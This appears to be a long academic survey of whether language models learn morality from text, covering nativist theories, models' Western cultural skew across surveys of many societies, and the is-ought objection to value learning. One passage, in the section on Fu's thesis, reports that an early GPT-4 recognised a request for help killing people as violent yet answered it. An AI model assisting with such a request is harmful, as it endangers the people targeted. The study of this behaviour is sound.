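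Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgment is a domain of its own or one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct. In the language models that Liga and colleagues studied, the same attention heads handled moral and other norms, the same individual neurons responded to both, and the preference for the better act formed at about the same layer for each. These models therefore don't seem to have learned a separate moral faculty from their training text, and if people have one, the models evaluate conduct differently from people.

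If a general learner can give the right verdicts in new cases, however it learned to, that refutes the nativist claim that no such learner could acquire moral distinctions. But a machine's success without an innate moral faculty is only weak evidence against the claim that people in fact have one.

### Fu's argument

In the doctoral thesis *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, Fu (2023) uses language models to argue against this claim about people. Fu takes Sripada and Stich's account of what a mind must do to acquire and apply norms, sets aside its implication that the mechanisms involved are specific to morality, and asks whether GPT-4 does the same things.

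Fu gave GPT-4 the standard trolley problem, which it recognised. Then Fu posed as a kindergarten teacher who could give a single sweet either to a child in one room or to five children in another. Despite the trolley-like wording, GPT-4 treated this as a question of fairness and suggested ways to include all the children. When Fu described committing plagiarism, GPT-4 responded that it was wrong and recommended retracting the paper and apologising. Fu's last case, taken from OpenAI's report, is a request for help with killing people. An early version of GPT-4 recognised that the request was violent but answered it anyway, while the released version refused.

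Fu concludes that GPT-4 is capable of a form of moral cognition and that a general learning system can therefore acquire moral norms. In Fu's view, this further refutes the claim that human moral cognition is domain-specific.

Four conversations are weak evidence even for the first of these conclusions. GPT-4 had certainly read about trolley problems and plagiarism, and advising someone to apologise is different from being motivated by a norm oneself. The last conclusion doesn't follow from the other two. A nativist would point to differences that Fu concedes, namely that children learn norms early and without huge amounts of text, and that machines lack human emotions and agency.

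Fu also rejects Nichols's theory that people learn morality by Bayesian inference, partly because people often treat evidence against their moral beliefs as a threat to their self-image. Fu proposes no other general mechanism, so the thesis does not explain how children, who have much less evidence, could do what GPT-4 does.

### How the nativist predictions have fared

Nativist theories imply that a learner without the innate part of morality would have particular gaps in its moral understanding. These predictions are about a learner with the same evidence as a child, so large models are only a loose test of them.

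Mikhail's theory implies that such a learner would fail on new cases that differ only in structure. Language models have mostly not failed in this way. GPT-4 and Claude 2 distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect even in newly generated dilemmas. The theory also suggests that irrelevant features such as wording might sway the learner. These features often do sway models, though they sway people too.

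A learner with no moral grammar should also find non-human moralities as easy to learn as human ones. Dupre cites a study of language by Kallini and colleagues, in which models learned languages that follow human rules more easily than artificial ones, such as a language with reversed word order. Nobody seems to have tried this with moralities. A fair test would need an untrained model, because any model trained on human writing would already be biased toward human rules.

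If Haidt is right, language models should make their worst moral mistakes on matters that people feel strongly about but seldom discuss. Models do make mistakes about things people rarely write down, but the known examples include waving to a friend in one's own room, which hardly anyone feels strongly about. Empiricists would expect mistakes wherever models have little text to learn from, so these examples don't support one side over the other.

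Sripada and Stich's theory suggests that language models would have difficulty telling norms from habits and would have no inborn motive to follow norms. The first prediction looks wrong for large models, which can usually identify what kind of standard a case involves. Liga and colleagues also found that models often rate a harm to others as worse than the same harm to oneself. The second prediction fits the early version of GPT-4, which recognised a violent request but helped anyway until further training changed its behaviour.

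### An experiment that would tell us more

A better test would be to train a model on roughly what a child hears, teach it a new rule, and see whether it applies the rule only to causing harm or also to allowing it. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The third BabyLM challenge had no moral task, and the closest work, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), studies social bias in these small models.

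The design could follow Yang and colleagues, whose child-sized collections of text are about three-quarters transcribed speech. The rest includes short stories written by an AI model. The researchers would have to replace these, because the model had learned from an enormous amount of adult moral writing. They would also have to be careful about cleaning the text, because removing an insult could also remove the scolding that followed it. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the earlier BabyLM collection contained racist and sexualised material, and they have released a cleaned version.

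The researchers would then make two versions of the text, removing from both any remark that explains the difference between doing and allowing. One version would keep the ordinary scoldings. In the other, adults would blame children for allowing harm as often as for causing it. They would train an identical new network on each version.

Next they would teach both models that it is wrong to make an invented animal ill, using a few examples in which a child feeds it a bad berry. Models this small don't reliably learn from examples in a prompt, so this would take some fine-tuning. The researchers would then test whether each model also expects an adult to condemn a child who sees the animal about to eat a bad berry and does nothing. They would need to check separately that the models understand who caused what.

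If only the second model extended the rule to the child who does nothing, that would be good evidence that a general learner can pick up the distinction from about as much experience as a child gets, as Nichols's theory says. If neither model did, even after so many examples of blame for allowing harm, the network might have a bias of its own, or the fine-tuning examples might have been too narrow.

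At present, both models would most likely fail the check on who caused what. That would be weak evidence about innate morality, because children learn about causes by watching and touching things as well as by listening. Training the models on images too is an obvious remedy, but Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in BabyLM's image-and-text track has beaten the organisers' baseline models.

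## Cultural variation and the Western skew of learned morality

In the World Values Survey, researchers ask people in dozens of countries whether a man can ever be justified in beating his wife. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, report that 91% of respondents in New Zealand answered "never justified", compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A learner that gets its morality from people's judgments would learn different moral views from these two populations, so it matters whose judgments a language model has learned from.

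### What varies and what recurs

In 2010 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and two colleagues argued that psychologists had drawn conclusions about all humans from studies of people in Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. *Which Humans?*, a 2023 paper by Atari, Xue and colleagues, including Henrich, describes people in these societies as more individualistic and more trusting of strangers than most other people, and as less conformist, less respectful of authority and less loyal to their local groups. A manager who passes over her cousin for a better-qualified stranger might seem fair to most people in one society and disloyal to most people in another.

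Some moral judgments do recur almost everywhere. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases where the records included a moral judgment of such behaviour, people considered it good. But societies that approve of both helping relatives and returning favours can still differ on what to do when the two conflict, just as the manager's critics and defenders may disagree about the manager while approving of all seven behaviours.

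Nativists attribute the moral judgments that recur across cultures to inborn principles or foundations, and the variation to what each culture does with them. Empiricists such as Prinz reply that judgments recur because all societies face similar problems and find similar solutions, and vary because people's experience varies. Curry's theory fits either view, since natural selection or generations of trial and error could have produced ways to cooperate. The broad facts about variation therefore don't settle the dispute.

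Both sides also agree that people must learn the norms that differ between societies, whatever inborn help they have in learning them. For example, nativists accept that people have to learn whether Moroccans object to flirting on a bus.

### Why a learner inherits the skew of its data

If moral knowledge comes from experience, lopsided experience should produce lopsided knowledge. Atari and colleagues point out that people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet and to write things that AI companies can easily collect. English is also heavily overrepresented in training data. So language models are trained on far more text about how Americans judge each other's behaviour than about how Ethiopians judge each other's.

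Suppose a statistical learner is estimating how acceptable people in a small country find some behaviour, from 0 to 10 (the numbers here are invented). The average across all its training text is 6, mostly because of American writers, but four remarks from the small country average 2. Four remarks might be unrepresentative, so a sensible learner would combine them with the general average. If it gives that average as much weight as 12 remarks, its estimate for the small country is (12 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 16 = 5. With 400 remarks from that country, the estimate would have been about 2.1.

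This learner has three faults. When no country is specified, it answers 6, roughly the American view. For the small country, it answers 5 when the true answer may be 2. It therefore places the small country 1 point from the average instead of 4.

These faults can occur separately. A model could answer like an American by default and still describe Ethiopia accurately when asked. It could also estimate the size of the differences between societies correctly but assign them to the wrong societies. Suppose people in three countries rate singing in the street at 4, 2 and 0. Estimates of 3, 2 and 1 put the countries in the right order but halve the differences, while estimates of 0, 4 and 2 keep the size of the differences but get the order wrong.

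### The Western default

*Which Humans?* is the best-known early evidence of a Western default. Atari and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's GPT models the questions from the World Values Survey, sampling 1,000 answers to each, and compared the results with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant the culture, the less its people's answers resembled the model's. The correlation was −.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

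The skew also appeared in how the model grouped concepts. When asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, WEIRD people tend to choose hair and beard, which are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, which are used together. On tasks like this, the model's answers were most like those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. On some dimensions of the survey, though, its answers were unlike those of any nation.

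That model is old and came from an American company, but newer models from other countries show a similar lean. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with survey participants from both countries, using the World Values Survey and a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory. All the models answered more like the American participants. The developer's nationality seems to matter less than one might expect, perhaps because Chinese and American companies train on much of the same text.

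"Western default" may still be too simple. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to rate how appropriate people find 150 everyday scenarios, first without naming a society and then for each of 90 societies. In three of the four models, the ratings without a named society were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. In the fourth, the United States was second closest. But when the researchers compared the same ratings with those given by people in each society, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model.

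These models seem to use a picture of America as their default, and that picture isn't quite accurate. The inaccuracy isn't very surprising, because the Americans who write the advice columns and film scripts found online aren't a random sample of Americans, and people don't write down everything they think.

A model's cultural default matters most when someone asks for advice, because people seldom explain their culture first. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, on topics such as an arranged marriage or a parent's wishes for one's career. Besides an American baseline, the prompts named one of nine other countries, used its language, or did both. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers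 of people in the same country. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India.

These numbers are shaky. The two scoring models agreed only moderately, with a correlation of .58, and the study often compared advice on one subject with survey answers on another, such as advice about an arranged marriage with views on divorce. The gap for Germany was 0.68, not much smaller than the gap for India, so part of the gap may be a difference between advice and survey answers that has little to do with the West. An adviser may tell a stranger to make up her own mind just to avoid deciding for her. The models also weren't individualist about everything. When asked whether to challenge a manager, they recommended more deference than the surveys would predict.

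### Mistakes about other societies

A model that defaults to Western views could still know a great deal about other societies. Researchers test this by naming a society and asking the model what people there think.

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) compared language models' predictions of people's moral values with questionnaire answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The questionnaire covered six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, and repeated each query ten times. The models tended to overestimate how much people care about moral matters in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and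 Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated care in particular and underestimated purity.

The journalist Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes two follow-ups. In the first, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and prompted the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The second used a questionnaire based on Curry's theory and data from 63 countries, with the same result. The errors therefore don't depend on one list of moral values or on prompting in English.

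Differences in how people answer questionnaires may explain some of these underestimates. People in some countries may be readier than others to choose "strongly agree" on any questionnaire, which would make them look more morally concerned than they are. A model that ignored this habit would seem to underestimate their morality. Its predictions of their answers would still be wrong, but not because it represented them as less moral than they are, as the word "stereotyping" suggests. The participants also took the survey online, so they may be better educated and more connected than other people in their countries.

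Japan shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is using a stereotype. In Jeripity Venkata's study, Japan was the only country whose users got advice less individualist than local survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated picture of Japan. But the study's measure, which draws on attitudes to divorce, religion and authority among other things, ranks Japan as the most individualist of the ten countries, well ahead of the United States. If that ranking is wrong, the gap may come from the measure rather than from a stereotype.

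Eriksson and colleagues also found larger errors for less developed societies, with development and error correlated at −.52 to −.77 across the four models. Most of this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for two features of the survey answers. Less developed societies tended to have more unusual norms, and their average ratings varied less from one scenario to the next. A model might do badly on such a society because the norms there are harder to guess, even if its training data included as much about that society as about others.

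### Differences that shrink

The September 2026 study by Eriksson and colleagues is also the most thorough test of whether models understate how much societies differ. It used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (inappropriate) to 2.5 (appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings in each society.

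For each scenario, they compared the spread of the model's 90 estimates with the spread of the 90 survey averages. A ratio of 1 would mean the model had the size of the differences right. The average ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49, so the models estimated less than half the real variation. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so simply avoiding extreme numbers doesn't explain the low ratio.

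The models were also poor at estimating which societies were stricter about what. Across societies, the average correlation between their estimates and the survey was between .23 and .33. Correcting for noise in the data raised it only to between .26 and .40. Such models predict norms within the United States much more accurately.

| Model | Estimated variation as a share of real variation | Average correlation across societies |
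|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 |

The models were fairly good at telling which societies disapprove of kissing and flirting, but poor at telling which disapprove of talking or reading a newspaper. In general, they did better on behaviours that people objected to mainly as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind. Guidebooks, for example, warn travellers about kissing in public but rarely mention where they shouldn't read a newspaper. With only 15 behaviours, this explanation remains a guess, but it fits what one would expect of models that learn from what people write.

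The survey wasn't representative of each country, since on average 70% of a society's participants were students, but this doesn't seem to explain the poor results. The averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely helped. The samples also matched representative surveys fairly well on other questions, such as belief in God.

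*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared models with international surveys of moral attitudes and found that the models tended to show smaller differences between countries than the surveys did. The models' groupings of countries also matched those in the survey data poorly.

### Asking in another language

The language of a prompt does change models' moral answers, but often without making them more like the answers of people who speak that language. A model prompted in Arabic, for example, would not necessarily draw on Arabic writing and answer more as Arabic speakers do.

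Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether various actions are justifiable, in the languages that survey researchers had used in each country. The answers varied considerably by language, but they were most like the local population's in WEIRD countries, and they made WEIRD and other countries look more alike than they are. The model condemned dodging fares, cheating on taxes and taking bribes almost completely in every language, more harshly than people generally do. But its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

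Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. This closed between 22% and 69% of the gap between the estimated and real variation, depending on the model, but raised the correlations by at most .12. When they combined each of four countries with each of four languages, the extra variation matched real differences better in two models but not in the other two. A language is a poor guide to a society when many societies share it. Algeria and Saudi Arabia could be compared directly because participants in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

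Models can respond to the same cue in opposite ways. Jeripity Venkata compared prompts that named the user's country in English with prompts that named it in the local language. Using the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly more individualist, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 openly available models on moral cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their collections has separate answers from speakers of each language, so a model working in Hindi gets credit for agreeing with Hindi speakers. The models still did best in English, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

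This could mean that the models apply Western morality to Hindi speakers' dilemmas, or just that they are worse at reading and reasoning in Hindi. We can't tell which from the scores alone, so Farid and colleagues used another model to classify the explanations that one of the models gave. Weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where appealing to duties was. The reasoning therefore varied less across languages than the verdicts did. This suggests that changing the language doesn't make a model reason about morality as a different community would, and that at least some of the differences in verdicts have causes other than culture.

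### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The Western skew could come from the text a model reads in pretraining, from the people and principles that shape its answers in fine-tuning, or from both. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 after pretraining alone, already tended to reproduce American norms, so the pretraining text must be part of the cause.

Fine-tuning probably adds its own skew. Atari and colleagues note that companies train models not to produce harmful content, and that societies disagree about what is harmful or offensive. If most of the people who rate a model's answers are Western, their idea of a polite and reasonable answer will shape what it says to everyone. Human feedback can also make a model unlike any population. GPT-4o-mini's attitude to fare dodging looks like an example. Few people are as strict about it, but a company has good reasons not to want its assistant to be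 relaxed about fraud.

Most of the evidence can't separate the two causes, because the researchers tested finished assistants. Farid and colleagues came closest by searching the training data of one open model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that also appeared in its moral explanations. For English explanations, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining. But pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's training text, so it would supply most of the matches even if fine-tuning had a large effect on the verdicts. A more direct test would be to give the 90-society survey to a pretrained model before and after each stage of fine-tuning, to see when each of the three faults appears or grows.

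### Naming the society and broadening the data

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which society to describe. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues in which naming the society reduced cultural bias for about 71 to 81% of 107 countries. This helps with the default, but it can't remove the other two faults, because Zewail and colleagues and Eriksson and colleagues found them in models that had already been told which society to describe.

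Relying on it may also be a bad idea. A woman in Lagos who asks whether to leave her husband might not want the average Nigerian's opinion, and a model that has learned little about Nigeria will fill in the rest from generalities.

Training on broader data would address the cause more directly, and some evidence suggests that it works. Zhou and colleagues found that BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages, was the least WEIRD of five older models, though it still leaned that way. But many regional models aren't built from scratch. According to Asia Times, SEA-LION, for Southeast Asia, and Kan-LLaMA, for the Indian language Kannada, build on American models by adding local vocabulary and cultural information. Such models may keep much of the original models' Western skew.

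More text in more languages also won't help with norms that nobody writes about. For those, developers would have to ask people, as researchers did in the 90-society survey. Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether the models lack the knowledge or have it and fail to use it when asked for a number. If they have it, better prompts or a little fine-tuning on survey data might be enough.

### The human-rights objection

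Some people doubt that a less Western model would be better. A model that agreed with the average view in every country would sometimes agree that it is acceptable for a husband to beat his wife.

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure this conflict. They had five models answer questions from the World Values Survey, and three models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. The judges matched human classifications about 91% of the time. The researchers conclude that less WEIRD models are 2 to 4% more likely to produce answers that violate human rights.

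Their own figures are less clear. The table's second column is a correlation measuring how strongly a model's answers favoured Western countries, with 0 meaning not at all. The last column uses the human rights declaration of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

| Model | Lean towards Western countries | Answers violating the Universal Declaration | Answers violating the ASEAN declaration |
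|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | .25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | .23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | .14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | .11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

GPT-4 did best and BLOOM did worst under the Universal Declaration, which fits the objection. But Qwen did about as well as GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model overall, and better than Llama-3. Under the ASEAN declaration, the two least Western models did better than GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. GPT-4 was also more capable than BLOOM, which alone could explain its better answers.

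Some of the supposed violations are factual claims rather than moral views. One question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, even though describing elections as unfair doesn't imply approval of the unfairness.

The same distinction answers much of the objection. A model can know that most people in a country think a husband should always know where his wife is, and say so when a researcher asks, without telling a user that those people are right. Correcting a model's mistakes about other societies, including its underestimates of how much they differ, therefore doesn't conflict with human rights. The objection still applies to the values a model uses by default, since it needs some values to give advice. It is a serious objection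 to the proposal that those values follow local majorities, though whether any society's norms are correct is a separate question.

The objection also doesn't show that the default should be Western. Zhou and colleagues point out that African, Asian and Latin American states were among those that supported the Universal Declaration in 1948. People within every country also disagree, which a national average doesn't show. The 23% of people in Tajikistan who said that beating a wife is never justified are as much a part of their society as the majority.

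### What this means for learning from experience

None of these faults shows that a general learner can't acquire moral concepts. A traveller may know what rudeness is without knowing that people in the next country find it rude to talk loudly on a train. The models did worst on this sort of local knowledge. Nativists and empiricists agree that people have to learn it, since even an inborn moral faculty wouldn't include details such as how Algerians and Saudis differ over laughing in a queue.

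Empiricists can say they expected the skew, but that gives them little advantage. A nativist who thinks culture sets the parameters of an inborn moral grammar would also expect a learner to absorb the settings of the culture it mostly reads about. Evidence that distinguishes the two views would have to come from the limits of learning. If some societies' moralities were harder for models to learn than others, even with equally good evidence about each, that might reveal a bias in the learner. Nobody can conclude this from present models, which have much better evidence about some societies than others.

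Farid and colleagues found that only about 3% of the words and word parts in OLMo's English explanations matched the retrieved training text word for word, and that the overlap was similarly low in the other languages. They conclude that the model had formed abstractions and wasn't reproducing its training text. The low overlap rules out simple copying, but the model could still have closely paraphrased that text, which would leave few exact matches.

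The skew is a bigger problem for the optimistic argument's claim that human writing contains enough of the right experience. That claim looks true for a learner predicting what Americans will think of laughing at a job interview. For most of the 90 societies, either the writing models were trained on doesn't contain enough of that experience, or the models haven't learned to use it. A child growing up in any of these societies gets the missing evidence from people's everyday reactions, such as a frown from someone on the bus.

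## Whether facts about human judgement can yield what ought to be done

Suppose developers fixed every fault described in the last section, and a model could report exactly what people in each of the 90 societies think of laughing in a queue or beating one's wife. The model would know what people judge to be right and wrong, but it might still not know whether those judgements are correct. The optimistic argument needs accurate reporting, but it also assumes that the values in the human record are close to the right ones.

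### Hume's gap and Moore's question

In 1739 Hume complained that writers on morality begin with ordinary statements about God or human affairs, all using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly switch to "ought". He wanted to know how the new relation expressed by "ought" "can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it" (the logician Gillian Russell quotes the passage in full in *How to Prove Hume's Law*). Philosophers have drawn from this the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises, which they call Hume's Law or the is-ought gap.

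G. E. Moore's open question argument, from 1903, is about meaning. If "good" just meant "what most people approve of", it would be silly to ask, "Most people approve of this, but is it good?", just as it is silly to ask whether a bachelor is married. But someone who understands every word of the question can still wonder about the answer. Moore thought the same was true of any attempt to define "good" in natural terms, and concluded that goodness isn't a natural property. He called the mistake of defining it that way the "naturalistic fallacy".

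People often confuse Hume's argument with Moore's. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), for example, uses Moore's term "naturalistic fallacy" for Hume's problem. But Moore's argument can fail even if Hume's is sound. Whether water is H2O was an open question until chemists settled it. Goodness could likewise turn out to be a natural property, even though nobody can discover this by thinking about the word. Moore's conclusion would then be wrong, but Hume's Law would still hold, because anyone who argued "this makes people happy, so it is good" would need the discovery about goodness as an extra premise.

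Hume's argument is a problem for a system that infers that an act is wrong from records of people condemning it. A developer could try to skip that inference by defining "wrong" as "condemned by the people we asked", but Moore's argument is a problem for that definition.

### The objection to value learning

Applied to AI, Hume's argument goes roughly like this.

1. The data for value learning record what people say, choose or judge.
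2. Statements about what people say, choose or judge are purely factual.
3. No conclusion about what ought to be done follows from purely factual premises.
4. Training finds patterns in the data and adds no premise about what ought to be done.
5. So a system trained only on such data has no warrant for any conclusion about what it ought to do.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback puts people's preferences in the place of their values, an idea it traces to the economic theory that choices reveal what people want. Even an openly moral verdict, such as those that Delphi learned from, enters the data as the fact that somebody gave it. (Talat and colleagues' criticism of Delphi was partly about this.)

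Suppose a model were trained perfectly, but only on the newspapers, sermons, court reports and household manuals printed in a slaveholding American state in the 1840s. It would classify helping someone escape from slavery as theft, and it would distinguish harsh masters from lenient ones much as local readers did. Its moral judgements would be terribly wrong even though it had learned that society's values about as well as anything could.

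More text would help up to a point. People who escaped from slavery wrote about it, and abolitionists printed what they wrote. A model that also read this would learn that people disagreed, but it couldn't settle the matter by counting how many people held each view. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, mention a vote at Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, where delegates decided by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote. The state had begun to abolish slavery decades earlier. A system could record the result perfectly without learning anything about whether the majority was right.

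### Prior's tea-drinkers

The third premise is a claim about logic, and in its simple form it seems to be false. The logician Arthur Prior published counterexamples in 1960. Pigden (2025) presents them as a pair of arguments in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by Russell. The first argument has one premise.

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

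The second uses that conclusion as a premise.

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be. Hume's Law fails whether or not the "either-or" sentence is a moral claim. If it is, the first argument derives a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, the second derives a moral claim from two premises that aren't moral.

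Another apparent exception comes from the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. If that is right, "Anna cannot save him" entails "it is not the case that Anna ought to save him".

Russell's repair starts with a new definition of a normative sentence. Logicians often represent "ought" with a set of possible worlds, some of which are ideal. "Everyone ought to keep their promises" is true if everyone keeps their promises in all the ideal worlds. Russell counts a sentence as normative if changing only which worlds are ideal could turn it from true to false. "Tea-drinking is common in England" isn't normative, because it stays true whichever worlds are ideal.

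The repaired law is that a normative conclusion never follows from premises that aren't normative, unless the premises guarantee that the conclusion is true whichever worlds are ideal. If the exception doesn't apply, there is some situation in which the premises are true and a different choice of ideal worlds would make the conclusion false. The premises would still be true under that choice, because they don't depend on which worlds are ideal. Since the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, the argument is invalid.

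This deals with all three cases. In the first tea argument, the "either-or" sentence is normative, but the fact about tea makes it true whatever is ideal, so the exception applies. In the second, the premises together are normative because, with the tea half ruled out, their truth depends on what ought to happen to New Zealanders. If Anna can't save the man, she doesn't save him in any possible world, including the ideal ones.

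None of these exceptions helps value learning. The premise "most people condemn reading a friend's diary" does not entail the conclusion "nobody ought to read a friend's diary". If we instead treat worlds in which people read their friends' diaries as the ideal ones, the premise stays true but the conclusion becomes false. The objection's third premise therefore still holds in a form strong enough to support the objection.

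Pigden points out that the same kind of proof shows that claims about the future don't follow from claims about the past, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about the future. There is also a gap between the objection's third premise and its conclusion. Past sunrises are excellent evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though they don't logically guarantee it. Similarly, people's judgements could be good evidence about what is right without entailing it.

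Facts about human judgement are good evidence of what ought to be done only if people are reasonably reliable about morality. That is harder to check than a forecast. We can test a prediction that the sun will rise by waiting until morning, but we have no list of correct moral answers to compare people's judgements with.

### Principles from outside the data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's solution is a hybrid system that takes its ethical principles from moral philosophy and uses observation only to find out whether an action satisfies them. One of these principles is the generalisation principle, which comes from Kant. It requires that a person be able to believe rationally that her reasons for acting would still hold if everyone who had those reasons acted the same way.

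Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because she wants one and can get away with it. If everybody with those two reasons stole, the shop would install security and she could no longer get away with it. Her plan depends on other people not following it, so it fails the test.

The same test applies to machines. Suppose an engineer programs a driverless ambulance to use its siren whenever this would get it to its destination sooner, even when there is no emergency. If all ambulances did that, drivers might start to ignore sirens, and then using one would no longer save time. Whether drivers would do so is a factual question that researchers can answer by asking or watching them. People's attitudes therefore help determine whether the plan passes the test, but the test itself doesn't depend on them.

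The generalisation principle doesn't obviously rule out slavery, though. A planter's reasons might be that he wants labour and the law lets him buy it. Everyone with those reasons could act on them, and many did. To rule out slavery, the hybrid needs another of its principles, respect for autonomy, which forbids plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans unless those people have given informed consent. Kim and colleagues list enslavement among the extreme violations. A system with this principle would condemn slavery no matter how many people in its data approved of it.

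That is an advantage over copying only if the principle is right. Kim and colleagues argue that someone who overrides another person's choices must, to be consistent, accept that others may override hers for the same reasons. Many philosophers doubt that wrongdoing always involves such inconsistency, and Kim and colleagues don't try to persuade them. The proposal also requires the part of the system that makes ethical decisions to consist of explicit rules, which is not how language models work.

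*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly favours axioms chosen in advance, but its main example is less controversial. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, a system that merely copied her would have the same circular preferences. An axiom that rules out such preferences prevents this. People easily agree on such an axiom partly because it rules out so little, and a planter's preferences could satisfy it.

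### Closed specifications and free lunches

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that designers only move the is-ought gap if they assume a moral framework and use data just to fill in the details, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. For instance, they might assume that each person's values form a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and then estimate the scores from data. That assumption may also be false, if values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

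Spizzirri's larger objection is to values that a system can no longer revise. For example, developers might train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as their explicit approval. After years of friendly conversation, users might approve things they would once have refused, because the assistant has learned that trusting users are easier to help. The assistant would still be getting explicit approval, but that approval would no longer serve the purpose of asking for consent. Spizzirri considers regular retraining insufficient and wants systems whose values develop through constant involvement in human moral discussion.

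This may well be a good way to deal with new kinds of wrong. It is less clearly an answer to Hume, and Spizzirri doesn't think there is one. Spizzirri uses "the normative domain" to mean the human practice of moral reasoning, not a moral truth independent of it. An assistant constantly involved in moral discussion in Charleston in 1845 would have been talking with people who defended slavery. Unlike a frozen model, it would have had a chance of hearing better arguments, but they might not have persuaded it.

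The philosopher Luca Rivelli, in IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025), combines the is-ought gap with two other problems in what he calls the Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle. According to this principle, people still have to make some of the ethical choices no matter how a machine learns ethics from data.

Training on books about ethics doesn't avoid this problem. Rivelli says that to a language model, "lying is wrong" is a fact about which words people put together. The books also contradict each other. If developers include only the books they agree with, they have chosen between the theories themselves, and if they include every book, the model has no basis for preferring one theory.

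His second problem comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm can do better on the problems we care about only if its built-in assumptions suit them, and people choose those assumptions. Rivelli's example is a hospital program that estimates each patient's risk and flags anyone above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the hospital gets few false alarms but misses some patients in the early stages of an illness.

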